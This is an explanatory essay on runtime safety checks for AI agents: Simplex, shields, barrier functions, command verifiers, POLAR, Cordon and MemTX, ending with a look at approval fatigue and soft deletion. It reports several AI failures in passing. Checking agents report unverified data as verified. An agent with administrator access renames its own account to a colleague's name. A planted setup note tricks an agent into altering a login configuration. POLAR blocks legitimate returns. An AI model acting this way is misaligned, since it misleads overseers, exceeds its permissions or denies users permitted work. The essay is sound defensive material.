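A moving machine often cannot simply stop when a check fails. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* proposes a solution called Simplex, which combines a simple controller that engineers can trust with a complex one that performs well. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation from Sha's research group, describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one. The lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* show a third part between the two controllers, which checks for safety and switches to the simple one when necessary.

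For example, a program can sort a list with a fast but untested routine, then check that the result is in order and contains every item. If the check fails, the program sorts the original list with a slow routine that has been proved correct. The final list is correct no matter who wrote the fast routine.

A controller cannot undo a crash, so the simple controller has to take over while it can still keep the system safe. The complex controller may issue a command only if the simple controller could keep the system safe from every state that might result before the next check. The robot in an earlier example needed 1.6 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If the safety check runs ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the simple controller has to take over and brake by the time an obstacle is 1.8 metres away.

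*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, summarises the paper's main claim, which is that reliability depends more on a simple core that secures the critical functions than on how diverse the components are. When three language models vote on a refund, the vote doesn't provide such a core, but a short program that can always hold the payment does. Some systems, however, have no simple controller that works. Schiaparelli, for example, had none that worked without the orientation estimate.

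### Shielding: ruling out actions in advance

Before the agent starts, a shield works out which actions are safe in each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) introduced shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the agent and replace only the unsafe actions it chooses.

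Whether an action is safe depends on more than the next state. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the agent has some strategy that avoids failure forever, whatever the environment does. A program can find these states by elimination:

W₀ = all states that are not failures

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ with at least one action whose possible results all lie in Wᵢ

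It repeats the second step until no more states drop out. The shield then allows an action only if all its possible results are among the remaining states.

In a simplified version of an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a tank holds 10 litres, and its valve, once opened, stays open for three steps and lets in up to 2 litres per step. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow the agent to open the valve at 8 litres, because the tank would then hold at most 10. By the third step, however, the tank could need room for 14. The shield allows the valve to open only at 4 litres or below, because from 5 litres the tank could overflow by the third step and no later action could prevent it.

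Avoiding every possible failure may leave the agent with no permitted action, so some shields allow a small probability of failure. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates such shields in two small grid worlds, one with slippery ground beside lava and one with an adversary that tries to catch the agent. The software automatically generates a model of the environment and computes the shield once, before training. The researchers trained agents with several risk thresholds and without a shield, averaging five runs for each setting. They report that in the world with the adversary, the shield let the agent concentrate on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

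This makes shields easier to build where a simulator of the environment already exists. The guarantee still covers only what the model contains. A shield for refunds could enforce that payments never exceed the price of an order, for any number of agents acting in any sequence, but it could not protect against a payment service that behaves in a way the model leaves out.

### Control barrier functions

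Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a program cannot list all the states. A control barrier function handles this with a number h(x) that is positive when the state x is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For a robot approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus the smallest distance allowed. A command u is acceptable if it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes under that command and α is a positive constant. The robot may approach quickly while the margin is large but must slow down as it shrinks. If the condition always holds, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0) × e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

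Many systems follow an equation of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes by itself and g how the command affects it. The condition then becomes

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α × h(x)

in which ∇h(x) gives the change in h for a small change in each part of the state. A program can solve this for the acceptable command closest to the one the planner wanted, so it interferes no more than necessary. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes applications to car safety systems and to a robot that has to walk across stepping stones.

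The formula assumes that the robot knows its state exactly and that commands take effect at once. Suppose it measures a distance of 3 metres to the wall and has to stay half a metre away, so h is 2.5 metres. With α = 1 per second, the condition allows up to 2.5 metres per second. But if the measurement can be wrong by ε = 0.1 metres, and a command takes τ = 0.3 seconds to take effect while the robot moves at v = 2 metres per second, the margin it can rely on is

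h − ε − v × τ = 2.5 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 1.8 metres

The robot must therefore slow from 2 to 1.8 metres per second. If the obstacle is a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, she covers another 0.45 metres during the delay, which leaves 1.35 metres. Her walking speed alone then exceeds the permitted closing speed of 1.35 metres per second, so the robot has to back away.

Brakes impose a further limit. A robot moving at 2.5 metres per second must slow down at 2.5 metres per second squared to keep its speed equal to the margin, but the brakes in the earlier example can manage only 2. A designer can include the braking distance in h, as Simplex does in its switching rule. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) also covers high-order barrier functions, for commands that affect the margin only indirectly, and adaptive ones, for systems with uncertain properties. None of these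 methods helps against a sensor whose error exceeds the assumed ε, such as the biased one on the Lion Air aircraft.

### Checking that a command is valid

A program can verify parts of a tool call exactly, even though no equation relates the call's text to its effect. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a verifier for shell commands, the typed instructions coding agents use to run programs. The verifier checks that the command's syntax is correct, that the program it calls exists and that the program accepts the options given. If it finds no list of options for a program, it skips the options check and lets the command through. A check typically takes 2.6 milliseconds and needs no language model.

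On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, the verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Checking only syntax and program names caught half of the invalid commands and flagged no valid ones. All the false alarms came from options that the verifier had failed to find in a program's help text. Althoubi reduced the false alarm rate to 7.0% by having the verifier abstain on one ambiguous type of option. The benchmark contained no errors with that type of option, so abstaining could not have lowered the share of errors caught.

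The false alarms would matter more in practice than in the benchmark, where 80% of the commands were invalid. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, 1,000 commands would produce about 19 correct alarms and 69 false ones. Althoubi therefore proposes that the verifier block a command only for errors in syntax or program names, and warn about doubtful options.

The same research measured how often edits to a program land in the wrong place. When an agent used line numbers to identify the text to replace and the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of the edits silently damaged the file. Edits that quoted the old text and required an exact match never caused silent damage. A procedure that also accepted close matches, but only when one was clearly better than the rest, made one silent error in 8,320 trials. It succeeded on only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for a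 looser procedure, but a refused edit leaves the file intact and the agent can try again. By analogy, a refund request should contain the order number and the expected amount instead of "the third order on the list".

A valid command can still be disastrous. This kind of verifier would have allowed the request that deleted PocketOS's volume, because that request was valid. Althoubi also tested only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, and all of them were valid, so every error in the tests was artificial.

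### POLAR: requiring a way back

*POLAR* scores how far a later call could reverse an action and uses that score to decide whether to block the action. Before a call that changes something, a program searches hand-written rules for a sequence of calls that would undo the change. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The program blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

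The researchers tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the weaker models did better on the airline tasks, with Qwen3-8B rising from 0.35 to 0.46. In the shop, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The call POLAR blocked most often in those runs was the return of delivered items, which it treats as having an irreversible outside effect.

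Customers often have good reasons to return things, so many of these blocks were probably mistakes. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, and the task score does not measure prevented harm. A separate test on the airline tasks included a version that recognised no way to undo anything, and so blocked nearly every change. It gained 0.087 and the full version gained 0.080, so searching for a recovery plan showed no benefit over blocking nearly every change.

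POLAR's rule would stop the refund agent from paying any refund. Reversibility is more useful for setting how much scrutiny an action gets in step 2 of the check than as a condition for allowing the action.

### Cordon: checking the whole task

A sequence of individually harmless steps can cause harm that checking each call separately would not detect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a breakdown. It reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and sends the summary to colleagues. Each step is normal, but together they may reveal the key.

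Cordon treats the task as one transaction with three phases:

- Prepare. The agent changes and deletes files in a separate copy, and Cordon holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which results each change or message draws on.
- Validate. Cordon tests the complete set of changes and messages against the user's intention, the agent's permissions and the system's rules.
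- Commit or abort. If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards them.

An approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time.

Running commands in a copy also reveals side effects that are not apparent from their text. In one test, a setup note contained an instruction to run a helper command that looked routine but added data to a sensitive login configuration. Cordon detected the change in the copy and blocked it. In another, a cleanup command stayed within its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the rules allowed. A trial run like this might have prevented the alleged September deletion, if the script had run in a copy and the junctions had not led outside that copy.

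In the main test of 45 tasks, each with a planted risk, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful action every time. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. On ordinary tasks from two other benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% for both on the other), so Cordon was not simply blocking everything. When a person approved every request, the average risky task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

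The researchers built the 45 tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so its perfect score may not carry over to other tasks. Cordon also depends on observing what a tool does. If a tool cannot describe its effects, Cordon either rejects it or records it as outside its protection. If it only records the tool, a harmful effect can still get through.

An outbox also does not suit tasks in which the agent needs the bank's answer before it can continue, because the question would stay in the outbox until the end of the task. A check of one task cannot detect harm spread over several. If the shop requires approval for refunds above $100, an agent could refund $540 without approval in six tasks of $90 each. The limit has to apply to the total refunded per order or per customer, and the checking program must keep that total itself.

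### MemTX: acting only on settled information

Several agents often share a memory, and one of them may act on a note that another has not finished checking. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that notes from a lookup that an order qualifies for a refund. The MemTX program stores the note as tentative. Before committing it, the program checks the strength of the note's evidence, whether the note is still valid, whether it conflicts with other records and whether anybody has withdrawn the information behind it.

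MemTX blocks an irreversible call in two cases:

- A tentative record is still awaiting a decision and was not part of the memory the agent started from. This includes the agent's own notes.
- The task is one that the system's operators have marked as affecting the outside world, and the memory contains no record that has passed all the checks for such tasks.

If a record later turns out to be false, MemTX withdraws the notes based on that record and lists any refund already paid as an effect it cannot undo.

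A program explored 5,530,160 states of this protocol, with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions, and found no violation of its rules. Verification had also exposed a fault in how MemTX handled aborted transactions. Li and colleagues then ran 24 simulated refund episodes with memories that five language models had produced. With MemTX, none of the models' memories led to a wrong irreversible action, whereas each of the eight other methods caused harm with at least one model. The researchers' rebuilt and extended version of Cordon completed half of the episodes with GPT-5.5 and caused harm in a quarter.

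The language-model tests used only the first blocking rule. The second is weaker than it sounds, because any fully checked record satisfies it, even one unrelated to the refund. Li and colleagues tested the second rule in separate runs, and success on their 90 main tasks hardly changed if the memory already contained checked records. If it contained none, the rule blocked some legitimate work, and up to four more tasks failed when they applied it only to tasks meant to affect the outside world.

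Harder cases exposed several ways to bypass MemTX's check. In some, a false tool result led to an irreversible action before the agent had tried to commit anything that MemTX could inspect. In others, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without stating where it came from, and every method failed with every model. MemTX also correctly rejected an outdated note the first time, but could accept it when the agent tried again in a new transaction, because it no longer flagged the note as late. A check should therefore keep a record of what it has refused and why.

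### Which errors would a check reach?

These tests all start with a fault that the researchers chose. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, instead examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together, mostly on questions that required research. For each run, a language model identified where the error began and which controls would have reached it:

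| Control | Share of failed runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agents did not use | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed at the start of the task | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Rules enforced while the agent runs | 32% |

A check that only tests an action against fixed rules would thus have covered about a third of the failures. Refreshing the state, as in step 3, would have covered somewhat more. The errors typically began less than a fifth of the way into a run, mostly as wrong decisions or invented facts. By the time an agent acts, its whole plan may therefore rest on a mistake, so the check has to compare the action with the original task, not just the agent's latest plan.

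In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that distances were "simulated" but still reported the places as verified. Even when agents detected a problem, none of their responses completely removed the error. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan.

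The percentages are judgements about what a control could have reached, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with the controls in place. They report checking by hand only the 11 runs in which the model placed the start of the error later than an earlier human label did. None of the runs changed an outside company's system, so the study covers errors that might lead to an irreversible action but not the actions themselves.

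Wang and colleagues also describe a run from a different benchmark in which an agent did change a shared system. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. It was logged in as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. A rule limiting the agent to the actions its task required would have blocked the renaming, but the agent would still have needed to find the right colleague.

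### When people approve by habit

Human review would have reached only a third of those failures, even assuming the reviewer paid attention. Althoubi points out that a person cannot examine every action of a fast agent. Waghmare and Sufi's rules, for example, would have required more than one approval per ordinary run on average. Someone who has approved a hundred correct refunds in a row may approve the next without reading it.

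An approval is worth less when the employee catches fewer errors. With the earlier figures of $5 per review and a 2% chance of paying $500 twice, a perfect reviewer prevents an average loss of $10 per refund, but one who catches fewer than half of the errors saves less than the review costs. Requiring approval may also make matters worse if the agent's designer removes other checks because a person approves everything.

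The shop can reduce the number of approval requests by letting fixed rules decide the clear cases. The remaining requests should show what is unusual, for example "this would be the second refund on this order". The approval screen should put the exact targets first, since Atlassian's reviewers had not verified them. The shop can also measure employees' attention by occasionally inserting a wrong request that cannot take effect and counting how many of them refuse it.

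Broad approvals create a similar problem, because an employee who clicks "always allow refunds" has approved amounts and customers that nobody has seen yet. Tying each approval to exact arguments prevents this but gives the employee more requests to review, so it is worth doing mainly for actions that could cause serious harm.

### Making fewer actions irreversible

Many actions need approval only because they take effect immediately and permanently. Soft deletion avoids this for data by hiding a file or record and keeping it for a set period before erasing it, as Railway does with its 48-hour delay. If the chance that a mistaken deletion is still unnoticed halves every day, a quarter of the mistakes would remain undiscovered after 48 hours and less than 1% after a week. The right period depends on how often somebody uses the data, because the mistaken deletion of data used only in a yearly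 report may go unnoticed for months.

Soft deletion does not protect data if the agent can also erase it permanently, so permanent erasure should need a separate permission that the agent does not have. Keeping deleted data takes up storage, and sometimes the shop must erase it promptly, for instance when a customer is entitled to have her details removed. Those permanent deletions still need the full check.

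An agent can stage a message or payment, which means preparing it without releasing it. For example, a refund agent can save an email as a draft or schedule a payment for the end of the day, and anyone can cancel either without a trace before it goes out. Scheduling refunds in a batch also makes some errors easier to see, such as two payments for the same order. Staging delays the action, which is usually acceptable for a refund but not for an urgent warning.

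Permissions limit the damage an agent can do when the other measures fail. The refund agent needs to refund an order to the card that paid for it, up to the price of that order. It does not need to choose another account, change prices or delete records. If the payment service enforces these limits, an agent that makes a mistake can still refund the wrong order but cannot send the money to an account that didn't pay for it. A daily limit of $2,000 would also stop the agent after four wrong refunds of $500, even if all four had passed the check.
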